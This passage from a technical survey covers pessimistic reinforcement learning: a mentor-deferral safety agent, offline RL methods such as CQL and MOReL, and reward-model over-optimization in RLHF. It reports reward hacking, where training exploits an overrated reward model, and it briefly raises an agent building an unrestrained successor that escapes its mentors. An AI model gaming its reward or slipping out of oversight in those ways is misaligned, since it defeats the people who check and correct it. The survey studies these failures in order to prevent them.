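3. As with the twins, the data so far cannot have changed the ratio of the two models' weights.
4. Added up over all world-models and all such programs $q$, the agent's probability of permanent loss from now on is at least $2^{-b}M_{\text{stop}}(h)$. This reaches $2/(L+1)$, and so sets off the trigger, when $M_{\text{stop}}(h)$ is at least $2^{b+1}/(L+1)$.

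The same calculation applies to the moment just after an action. An action that would lead to a moment with a high stopping probability has an expected value of −1 or less. The agent acts for itself only when its best action is worth more than −1, so it never chooses such an action.

For a particular event $E$, this leads to a simple sufficient condition. If

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

where $C$ is another constant, the agent never causes $E$ until one of its mentors has done so. If the designer also trusts the mentors never to cause $E$, it never happens through anyone's choice of action. The trigger also works after the fact. When a simple event happens for the first time, a mentor immediately takes over and can shut the agent down.

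Each extra bit needed to describe $E$ doubles the required $L$. The constant $C$ depends on the machine that runs the programs, and Ebtekar and Cohen give no value for it. If $C$ were 10, an event that takes 20 bits to describe would require an $L$ of about 1.1 billion. The trigger would then respond to a probability of permanent loss of about two in a billion, and the bound on safety deferrals would rise from 690,000 steps to about 740 billion. With the same $C$, an $L$ of 999 would not satisfy the condition for any event.

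A mentor may have to set more than one precedent. If the agent causes $E$ for the $n$th time, then

$$n\,\log_2^2(n+1) > \frac{L}{2^{K(E)+C}}.$$

If $L$ is 1,000 times the minimum for $E$, the agent cannot be responsible for any of the first 36 occurrences of $E$. This helps when $E$ is harmful, but a designer who sets $L$ high enough for complicated disasters also makes the agent leave many simple, harmless things to its mentors. An extreme example is the event "the agent or a mentor has taken an action", which happens for the $n$th time at step $n$. If $L$ is 1.1 billion and $C$ is 10, and we ignore the few bits needed to describe this event, mentors would have to choose roughly the first 6,500 actions.

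$E$ can also be the event that someone takes an action that no mentor would ever take. With a large enough $L$, the agent never takes such an action. But a program that checks for this event has to contain a description of the mentors. If the shortest description takes 1,000 bits, $L$ must be at least $2^{1000}$, so Ebtekar and Cohen restrict this result to mentors that are short programs.

### What the agent achieves

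The capability theorem compares the agent with its best mentor. At each step $t$, let $\Delta_t$ be the value of the best mentor's policy in the true environment minus the value of the agent's policy, or 0 if the agent's is higher. Both values start from the current history. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t^{2}\right] = O\!\left(T^{2/3}\log T\right).$$

The theorem limits the sum of *squared* shortfalls, where each shortfall already includes all discounted future rewards. The average squared shortfall goes to zero roughly as $T^{-1/3}$. The average shortfall also goes to zero, because a standard inequality limits the sum of shortfalls to the order of $T^{5/6}\sqrt{\log T}$. A second result is that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the expected number of steps with a shortfall of at least $\varepsilon$ grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$, so the share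 of steps on which the agent falls well short of its mentors goes to zero.

The exponent of 2/3 comes from a compromise over how often to start rollouts. The agent always prefers its own plan to imitating a mentor, based on its own estimates, so it can fall short only if those estimates are wrong or a mentor interrupts the plan. Frequent rollouts take up time, but if they are too rare, the agent doesn't learn what its mentors could achieve. If the chance of starting a rollout falls as $t^{-1/3}$, the losses from both problems grow at about the same rate, $T^{2/3}$. Rollouts also have to become longer, because the agent can't tell from a short one whether the mentor's behavior leads to a large loss later.

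The constants are enormous because the main terms contain $L^2$. With two equally likely mentors, $L = 999$, a discount factor of 0.99 and $w(\mu) = 0.001$, the bound guarantees an average squared shortfall below 0.01 only after about $1.6\times10^{30}$ steps. Like the corresponding result for Cohen and Hutter's agent, the theorem also does not account for harm already done.

### Two idealized pessimists compared

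Both designs give control to a mentor when the agent's forecast is bad enough, but they differ in most other respects.

| | Cohen and Hutter | Ebtekar and Cohen |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent chooses | Highest worst-case value over its most probable world-models | Highest expected value, with $-L$ among the possible rewards |
| Mentors | One | Several |
| Performance | Eventually at least matches the mentor, at no stated rate | Squared shortfall against the best mentor of order $T^{2/3}\log T$ |
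| Chance of causing $E$ first | At most $(1-\beta)/(c_E\,w(\mu))$ | Zero if $L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$ |
| Events covered | Those a program can check within set limits on time and memory | Those a program can check at all |

Golden Handcuffs is the simpler construction because its agent does not have to rank its world-models, keep a separate set of beliefs about the mentor, or sample from either to decide when to ask for help.

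Its safety condition also does not depend on the prior weight of the true environment, $w(\mu)$. A worst-case rule protects the agent only if the true model's twin has enough weight to stay in the agent's set. An average includes every model's twin, however small its weight, and the twins together always make up a fixed fraction of the agent's beliefs. The safety proof therefore holds for any history, whichever environment produced it.

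The difference is large in complex environments. Suppose the shortest description of the true environment takes 1,000 bits, so its prior weight is $2^{-1000}$, and $E$ adds 20 bits. To keep the probability of failure below 1 percent, Cohen and Hutter's agent would need a $1-\beta$ of about $10^{-309}$, unless long training under the mentor had first raised the true model's weight. The $L$ that Golden Handcuffs needs does not change. The environment's complexity does affect Golden Handcuffs' bound on safety deferrals, but only logarithmically. Lowering the prior weight from 0.001 to $2^{-1000}$ multiplies that bound by 100.

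### No experiments yet

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is incomputable, and nobody has tested it experimentally. They note that the agent could use a narrower class of world-models, as Cohen and Hutter's does, and defend only against events that a program can detect quickly. The resulting algorithm would still be very slow. Some recent research proposes that deep neural networks succeed because they approximate the same kind of ideal Bayesian prediction. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that, if this is right, designers could adapt existing machine-learning methods.

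*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) describes an earlier, related way to make a neural network agent cautious, which is to add the same constant to every reward. In theory this leaves the best policy unchanged, but it affects learning in the same way as starting the network with different value estimates. With a positive constant, familiar actions soon look better than untried ones, whose estimates still start low, so the agent sticks to what it knows. A negative constant makes it explore. The method improved results on several kinds of task, including learning from recorded data, but the paper has no theory for choosing the constant. It also doesn't test a mentor override or protection against unprecedented events, so its results are weak evidence about whether Golden Handcuffs would work.

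Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments will have to show whether any $L$ gives an acceptable balance between performance and safety, since the agent cannot tell good novelty from bad. It is also unclear how well the mentors would cope, because each takes over in a situation that the agent and the other mentors created, and may never have faced anything like it. A mentor may also be powerless if the agent has already built a successor without the same restraints.

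## Conservative learning from recorded behavior

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is purely theoretical, but researchers have trained thousands of pessimistic agents in offline reinforcement learning. An offline agent learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded behavior, such as patients' treatment histories or hours of human driving. Because it makes no new trials, it cannot enter a trap while it learns, but it also cannot check its guesses. The usual argument for optimism is that an agent corrects an overestimate by acting on it. An offline agent's overestimates stay uncorrected unless it resumes exploring after training, which favors pessimism instead.

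### Two arms and a frozen record

Suppose an agent receives the record from the two-arm example, with 900 pulls of arm A averaging 0.60 and 4 pulls of arm B. It must pick one arm and keep pulling it, without learning from the results.

The optimist picks B, whose upper bound is 1. If B's true average is 0.50, the optimist loses 0.10 on every pull. When it could learn from its own pulls, it returned to A after losing about 28 units. Now it can't learn from them, so it never returns and loses 100,000 units over a million pulls. The pessimist does exactly as well as before, because it pulls only A in both cases.

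An optimist's loss is at most the width of its chosen arm's interval. That was a good guarantee when each pull narrowed the interval, but with a fixed record the width doesn't change, and the optimist tends to choose the arm with the widest interval. The pessimist's loss is still at most the width of the *best* arm's interval. Offline, no rule can collect the data that would narrow that interval, so the pessimist gives up nothing by not exploring.

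A greedy agent chooses wrongly when B's past rewards have been unusually high by chance. If B gives 1 or 0 with equal probability, four pulls produce at least three successes 31 percent of the time, and the agent then picks B permanently.

More arms make this much worse. Suppose the record holds 20 arms like B instead of one, each with four pulls and a true average of 0.50. The chance that at least one of them has a recorded mean of 0.75 or more is 99.9 percent, so the greedy agent almost never picks A. On average it estimates about 0.93 per pull for its choice and receives 0.50. Each of the 20 estimates is unbiased by itself, but the agent picks the highest one, which is very likely to be an overestimate.

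Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this a spurious correlation, because the agent's choice and the error in its estimate depend on the same data. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use an older name, the "optimizer's curse", and point out that with a finite record, only pessimistic evaluation can reduce the upward bias in the estimated value of the best choice.

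When actions lead to new states, the errors also spread. Many agents learn a Q-function, where $Q(s,a)$ estimates the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing with the agent's policy. Here value means the plain discounted sum of rewards, without the rescaling factor $1-\gamma$. Each entry in the record consists of a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. A standard method called Q-learning moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

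$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The record shows what followed action $a$, but the maximum covers every action in $s'$, including those that nobody took there. If the Q-function overestimates one of them, the maximum selects it and the error enters the estimate for $s$. Later updates pass the error to the states that lead to $s$. If every step adds an overestimate of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the total error approaches 100.

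The overestimate can grow far larger with neural networks. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) compared the value that trained agents predicted for their own policies with the reward those policies actually earned. One test used a record of mediocre performance by the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A common precaution is to train several Q-functions and use the lowest prediction. With two Q-functions, the predicted value was too high by about 26 trillion, and with 20 it was still too high by 885,000. The lowest of 20 predictions is still optimistic if all 20 networks overrate the same untried actions.

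### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Jin and colleagues' algorithm, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), is for tasks that last $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1. It works backwards from the last step. At each step $h$ it estimates the reward and the value of the next state from the record, then subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h$:

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\hat r_h(s,a)+\hat{\mathbb E}\left[\hat V_{h+1}(s')\mid s,a\right]-\Gamma_h(s,a),\qquad \hat V_h(s)=\max_a \hat Q_h(s,a).$$

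PEVI also clips $\hat Q_h$ to the range of possible values. The penalties must be large enough that, with high probability, no estimate is off by more than its penalty. The bonuses used in optimistic exploration already have this property, so PEVI subtracts them as penalties.

In problems small enough for the agent to count its data, the penalty can be on the order of $H/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the record shows action $a$ in state $s$ at that step. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with $H=10$ the penalty is 0.1 for an action with 10,000 recorded trials and 5 for one with four. For larger problems, Jin and colleagues assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known feature vector $\phi(s,a)$. The penalty is then a multiple of $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$, where $\Lambda$ is the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the record plus a small constant matrix.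 Tuyls and colleagues gave language models the same expression, without the square root, as a bonus for novelty.

If the penalties are large enough, $\hat V$ is a lower bound on what the agent's policy will really earn, from every state and at every step. The guarantee on the agent's performance follows in three steps:

1. The agent's policy earns at least the value that PEVI predicts for it.
2. PEVI subtracts a penalty that may have been unnecessary, so it can underrate the optimal policy $\pi^*$. The amount is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the path that $\pi^*$ follows.
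3. PEVI picks the policy with the highest predicted value, so that prediction is at least as high as the underrated value of $\pi^*$.

The agent's loss compared with the optimal policy is therefore at most

$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\right].$$

### What the record has to cover

This bound includes only the states and actions that the optimal policy would visit. The agent may have very little data on thousands of bad actions without performing any worse, because pessimism keeps it from choosing them. It does not need to know in advance which actions the optimal policy takes. Even if a poor policy produced the record and most of the steps were wasteful, the agent can do much better than that policy, as long as enough of the steps lie on the optimal path.

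Earlier theory usually required the record to cover everything that any policy could reach. In a problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions, the rarest combination can make up at most one ten-thousandth of the record, so the amount of data needed for such a guarantee is at least proportional to 10,000. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021), used a weaker requirement. Let $d^{*}(s,a)$ be the share of time that the optimal policy spends on action $a$ in state $s$, and $d^{D}(s,a)$ the share of the record devoted to it. They measured coverage by the worst ratio,

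$$C^*=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{*}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)},$$

and proved that, apart from logarithms, a pessimistic agent comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value with a number of samples of the order of

$$\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $S$ is the number of states. If the optimal policy itself produced the record, $C^*$ is 1. If that policy spends 10 percent of its time on an action that makes up 0.1 percent of the record, $C^*$ is at least 100, and the bound asks for 100 times as much data.

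A bound based on only the worst ratio can exaggerate the difficulty. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, derived a bound that adds up contributions from all state-action pairs. Apart from factors for the horizon and for randomness, each pair contributes $d^*/\sqrt{d^D}$. Suppose the optimal policy spends 99 percent of its time in a state that makes up 99.99 percent of the record, and 1 percent in a state that makes up the remaining 0.01 percent. The worst ratio is 100, so a bound proportional to $\sqrt{S\,C^*}$ has a factor of about 14, whereas the contributions add up to only about 2. Their full bound also scales each contribution by how much chance affects what happens next. In a deterministic environment with full coverage, the error therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the record grows.

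None of these guarantees is useful when the record contains nothing about the optimal path. The penalty is then as large as the whole range of values, and no algorithm can make up for the missing data. Jin and colleagues proved that for any algorithm there is a linear problem and a record on which the expected loss, divided by the uncertainty along the optimal path, is at least some constant. Ignoring logarithmic factors, PEVI's upper bound on loss exceeds this lower bound by a factor of $H$ times the number of features.

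### Is pessimism the best rule?

Xiao, Wu and colleagues showed in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) that pessimism has no advantage under minimax optimality, the most common worst-case standard, when a bandit agent learns from a fixed dataset. They considered rules that score each arm by its observed mean plus a multiple of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n is the number of times the arm appears in the data. The multiple is positive for an optimist, negative for a pessimist and zero for a greedy agent. A rule is minimax optimal if no other rule has a lower worst-case expected loss. All three kinds of rule are minimax optimal, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

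This is because the arm with the least data determines the worst case. Four pulls of B leave an error of the order of $1/\sqrt{4}$, or 0.5, so no rule can reliably tell whether B is much better or much worse than A. The pessimist fails badly if B is much better, and the optimist if B is much worse. Xiao and colleagues also proved that no rule can be best in every environment, because any rule that performs optimally in one has arbitrarily larger regret in another.

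To separate the rules, they introduced a criterion that divides an agent's loss by the error in estimating the best arm's value from the record. In the two-arm example, that error is on the order of $1/\sqrt{900}$, or 0.03, if A is the best arm, and 0.5 if B is. The pessimist's loss is at most a modest multiple of the error in either case. The optimist can lose an amount on the order of 0.5 even when A is the best arm, which is 15 times the error in A's estimate. A greedy agent can fail in the same way. Pessimism does best when the rules are judged by their worst ratio of loss to error. Jin and colleagues' lower bound also divides the loss by the uncertainty about the best policy.

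The criterion penalizes an agent for missing a good action that appears clearly in the record, but not for missing one that barely appears. This is reasonable if competent people produced the record, because the good actions are then likely to be the common ones. It is less convincing if the record comes from random behavior or from people who never tried the best option.

### Lowering the values of missing actions

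PEVI needs a penalty that covers the error in every estimate, and such penalties are hard to compute for a deep neural network. Kumar and colleagues note that offline methods based on uncertainty estimates had generally performed poorly. Their own method, Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), does not estimate uncertainty. It changes how the agent learns its Q-function. Let $\pi$ be the agent's current policy, $\pi_D$ the policy that produced the record $D$, and $y$ the usual target for $Q(s,a)$. The agent minimizes

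$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\right)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\right].$$

The last term is the ordinary training error. The terms in the first bracket lower the values of the actions the agent would choose and raise the values of the recorded actions. The designer sets the strength of this effect with $\alpha$.

If the agent stores each value separately in a table, the minimum has a simple form:

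$$Q(s,a)=y-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_D(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

Suppose that in some state, action 1 makes up 90 percent of the recorded actions and action 2 makes up 10 percent, while the agent's policy chooses each half the time. CQL then raises the value of action 1 by $0.44\alpha$ and lowers the value of action 2 by $4\alpha$. The average value under the agent's policy falls by $1.78\alpha$. CQL never raises this average, whatever the agent's policy and the policy that produced the record.

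CQL therefore gives a weaker lower bound than PEVI does. If $\alpha$ is large enough to outweigh the sampling error, CQL's estimate of the policy's value in each state is a lower bound on the true value, but its estimate for an individual common action may be too high. Kumar and colleagues weakened the bound deliberately. Without the term that raises the values of recorded actions, the estimate for every action in every state is a lower bound, but the agent underestimates its policy's value much more. On the mediocre hopper record, the predicted value was too low by 157 without that term and by 7 with it.

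In the experiments, the penalty uses $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, a smooth version of the maximum, instead of the average value over the agent's policy. The penalty is then strongest for whichever action currently has the highest value, which is where a dangerous overestimate would be. The change takes about 20 lines of code on top of a standard algorithm. The proofs cover value functions represented by tables, linear functions and some neural networks, but Kumar and colleagues left a rigorous analysis for deep networks to future work.

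They also proved that CQL is equivalent to maximizing the return estimated from the record minus a penalty for departing from the policy that produced the record. In the example with two actions, that penalty is proportional to the same 1.78 as before. Pessimism about values and a penalty for unfamiliar behavior therefore describe the same calculation here. The next section uses the second description for the penalties on language models.

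### Planning in a model that stops at the edge of the data

An agent can also use the record to learn a model of the environment and practise inside it. This lets the agent combine pieces of behavior that never appear together in the record, but it may find actions that work only because the model is wrong. Two methods from 2020 make the model itself pessimistic.

In MOPO, which Yu, Thomas and colleagues introduced, the agent trains several neural networks to predict the next state and reward, and derives from them an estimate $u(s,a)$ of the model's error. It then maximizes the return inside the model with the reward

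$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. If the penalty is at least as large as the harm that the model's error can do to the value estimate, the penalized return of *every* policy is a lower bound on its true return.

Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues' method, MOReL, instead cuts off the uncertain regions. If the networks' predictions for an action differ by more than a threshold, the model sends the agent to a "halt" state that it can never leave and where it receives a reward of $-\kappa$ on every step. The agent then maximizes its return in this altered model, which is approximately a lower bound on the policy's true return. An agent trained with MOPO may cross a mildly uncertain region to reach a high reward on the other side, but MOReL's halt state prevents this wherever the disagreement exceeds the threshold.

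MOReL's halt state resembles the twin models in Cohen and Hutter's safety proof. Those twins cover every event that is simple enough to check, whereas MOReL relies on disagreement among a few networks trained on the same recorded data. If those networks make the same mistake, their predictions agree and MOReL does not detect the error.

### What the benchmarks measured

Researchers usually compare offline methods on D4RL, a collection of recorded tasks in which a score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. Kumar and colleagues reported the scores below in 2020, averaged over four training runs. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard online algorithm without protection against missing data. Behavioral cloning copies the recorded behavior. The fourth column gives the best result among three versions of BEAR and BRAC, earlier methods that keep the agent's policy close to the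 recorded one.

| Task and record | SAC | Cloning | Best earlier method | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged running robot, random record | 30.5 | 2.1 | 28.1 | 35.4 |
| Walking robot, mediocre record | 0.9 | 6.6 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| Hopper, mediocre and expert records | 1.6 | 111.9 | 4.0 | 111.0 |
| Hopper, random and expert records | 5.6 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| Four-legged robot in a medium maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
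| Robot hand turning a pen, cloned record | 23.5 | 56.9 | 26.5 | 39.2 |

CQL outperformed earlier methods most on records that mixed several policies and on the maze, where the agent had to join parts of different recorded paths. When the record came from a single policy, the earlier methods did about as well as CQL. On the pen task, CQL did worse than copying the recorded behavior, so a pessimistic method does not always make good use of a record.

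Pessimism also matters less when the record is large and varied. In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi trained new agents using only the experience that an online agent called DQN had recorded while learning 60 Atari games, about 50 million steps per game. The training algorithms had no pessimistic penalty, yet some of the new agents outperformed the fully trained DQN agent. Because DQN had explored throughout its training, the record contained many of its mistakes and their results.

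Kumar and colleagues also trained the algorithms on parts of the same record in five of the games. With 1 percent of the data, CQL scored 14,012 on Q\*bert, while the two algorithms without pessimism scored 384 and 343. With 10 percent, CQL scored 13,856 and the others 7,091 and 8,624. On Seaquest and Asterix, CQL led with 1 percent of the data, but with 10 percent one of the other algorithms did slightly better. CQL's smaller advantage with more data fits the theory, because as the record grows, counts rise and the unpenalized estimates become more accurate.

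These scores are out of date, but the basic mechanism is still in use. *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025) adds the CQL penalty to a method for training teams of agents on several tasks. Much of the newer research is about removing unnecessary pessimism. Li, Kuhn and Sutter looked for the least conservative estimate of a policy's average reward that still has only a small chance of being too high. Their estimate is the lowest average reward the policy would earn in any environment within a certain statistical distance of the record. They proved that, as the record grows, no less conservative estimate can keep the chance of overestimation equally low. Calculating this minimum is hard in general, and the running time of their method for doing so grows exponentially with the number of states and actions.

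In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Kim and Oh changed the target instead. CQL normally calculates its target from one recorded reward and its own estimate of the next state's value. Their method uses longer sequences of recorded rewards, which draws the estimates towards the value of the recorded policy and discourages unfamiliar behavior with less underestimation. They report that it consistently and significantly outperforms single-step methods on D4RL, and prove that it does at least as well as the recorded policy. Six years after CQL, researchers still use pessimism for offline learning, and excessive pessimism is still one of the main problems they work on.

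### Good behavior from wrong rewards

High benchmark scores do not prove that an agent has learned to pursue its reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms and replaced the true rewards in many of the records. The replacement was 0 on every step, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward with its sign reversed. An agent that maximized the reversed reward should have done as badly as possible.

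Agents trained on several hopper datasets with ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm, often did much better than both the recorded policy and a policy trained to copy it, whichever wrong reward they received. In a few cases they beat agents trained on the true reward. They also stayed upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged that.

Li and colleagues explain this by pessimism together with a bias in the data. A pessimistic agent avoids actions whose consequences the record does not show. Suppose that rewards can lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. With a reward of 0 on every recorded step, staying within the record is worth 0, while leaving it could be worth as little as −100. With reversed rewards averaging −0.5, staying is worth −50, which is still better than −100. The agent therefore behaves as if it were solving

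$$\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\tilde r}\quad\text{subject to never leaving the states and actions in the record},$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward it received, right or wrong. Li and colleagues proved that sufficiently pessimistic algorithms solve this problem approximately, and showed that the proof covers MOPO and MOReL among others. They call the resulting tendency to stay within the record a survival instinct.

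For the hopper, recording stopped whenever the robot fell. Li and colleagues also removed the final steps of these recordings before training with wrong rewards, so a falling robot entered states that the remaining data did not cover. The robot could stay in recorded states for long only by continuing to hop, which is close to the behavior that the true reward favors. Copying single actions did not keep the robot in those states, because an action can be common in the recordings and still lead to a fall several steps later.

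Without a helpful bias in the data, the effect mostly disappeared. Every recording of the two-legged running robot lasts 1,000 steps, whether it ran well or badly. In most cases, agents trained on these recordings with wrong rewards at best roughly matched the recorded policy. On the mixture of mediocre and expert recordings, they did worse the further the reward was from the true one. On records from many different policies, wrong rewards also generally led to worse results than the true reward. Among the algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, which are both provably pessimistic, were the most reliable, whereas CQL with wrong rewards failed almost completely on every record of the walking robot.

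Li and colleagues suggest measuring how much of a benchmark score comes from the data by training with wrong rewards as well. If the best possible score is $J^*$ and the worst result among the three wrong rewards is $J_{\text{wrong}}$, their measure is

$$\frac{J^*}{J^*-J_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

A best score of 100 and a worst wrong-reward score of 80 give a result of 5, and the result rises without limit as the two scores approach each other. A high value means that an agent can do well on the task while ignoring its reward, so the task is a poor test of how well an algorithm pursues rewards.

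A designer may be able to keep an agent safe by choosing its training data, even if the reward is wrong. Li and colleagues proved that if the record contains only safe states, and some policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will visit only safe states with high probability. They tested this on SafetyGymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, by deleting every step with a safety cost from the records and training ATAC and PSPI on the rest. The agents performed about as well as the best specialized algorithm for each task, although those algorithms were given the full record and the cost limit. Costs were generally low, except in tasks where the robot had to move in a circle. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary.

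Like Cohen and Hutter's mentor, the record supplies precedents. The agent may do what has a precedent and avoids what does not, so the protection depends on how safe the precedents are. If the record contains harmful behavior, the survival instinct may preserve it, and Li and colleagues warn that correcting the rewards afterwards may not remove social biases in the data. The proof also assumes that the agent acts in the same environment that produced the record. In a changed environment, an agent may take only familiar actions and still cause harm.

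Varied data can help an agent learn a better policy from the true reward, because they are more likely to cover a good one. But varied data also give the agent more ways to act while staying within the recorded behavior, so a wrong reward can steer it towards a bad policy.

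## Keeping trained models close to trusted behavior

Developers who train language models on human preferences also work with a reward that is wrong in places. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a network called the reward model learns to score answers so that the scores predict the comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the standard formula is

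$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}},$$

so an answer that scores one point higher has a 73 percent chance of winning the comparison. The developers then train the language model, which is the policy, to give answers with high scores.

This makes the policy a greedy agent with a fixed record. The reward model's scores are most reliable for answers similar to those that people compared. Training moves the policy towards the answers that score highest, including those that the reward model overrates. The greedy agent with 20 poorly tested arms almost always overestimated the arm it chose, and a language model chooses among far more than 20 texts. The scores keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which researchers call reward hacking or over-optimization.

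### When higher scores stop meaning better answers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect without paying for human judgments. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels. They then optimized a policy against a small model and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

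They measured how far the policy $\pi$ had moved from its starting point $\pi_0$ by the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

in units called nats. A policy that gives only the best tenth of its original answers, in their original proportions, has moved by $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats. Besides reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-1,000 is about 5.9 nats from the starting policy. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in gold score followed

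$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. If the formulas hold far enough, the whole gain has disappeared once the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak for best-of-$n$, or 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it still made accurate predictions at 60,000.

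Simple noise in the scores cannot explain the fall in quality. If each score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the quality, each extra point of score would add half a point of quality on average. Quality would rise more slowly than the score, but it would not fall. The reward model must therefore make other kinds of errors, such as ones that grow as answers become more unusual.

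Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. When fitted to these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, the reinforcement-learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, although a quadratic in $d$ did about as well.

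Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how far a given amount of data lets a policy move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers and provides no information about the rest. At best, the policy picks the best of the compared answers, and the best of $m$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the mean. If $K$ is the limit on KL divergence and $p$ is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

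$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Increasing $K$ beyond the logarithm cannot raise this limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. With $p=1$, expanding the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the useful KL divergence from 7.1 to 13.3 nats but raises the largest possible gain by only 37 percent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation in the peak gold score. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\ln M$ fitted about equally well. The tests only selected or reweighted sampled answers, so the rule still needs checking on trained policies and with human judges.

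### Several reward models instead of one

A designer can train several reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty, much as MOPO and MOReL do with models of the environment. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two pessimistic ways to combine the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$:

$$R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{var}}=\operatorname{mean}(R_i)-\lambda\operatorname{Var}(R_i).$$

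Suppose five reward models score three answers, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 4.0 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Bad, overrated by all | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |

The mean ranks both bad answers above the good one. Both pessimistic rules reject the bad answer that one model overrates, but not the one that all five overrate.

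Coste and colleagues used a setup like Gao and colleagues', with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and five reward models. In some runs they flipped 25 percent of the preference labels, because human judges often disagree. With best-of-$n$ sampling up to 12,500 answers, neither pessimistic rule led to over-optimization. The final gold score was up to about 30 percent higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and 70 to 75 percent higher when they were noisy. Taking the plain mean did lead to over-optimization when the labels were noisy.

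Under reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) eliminated it without notably lowering performance. With a single reward model, eliminating over-optimization required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance significantly.

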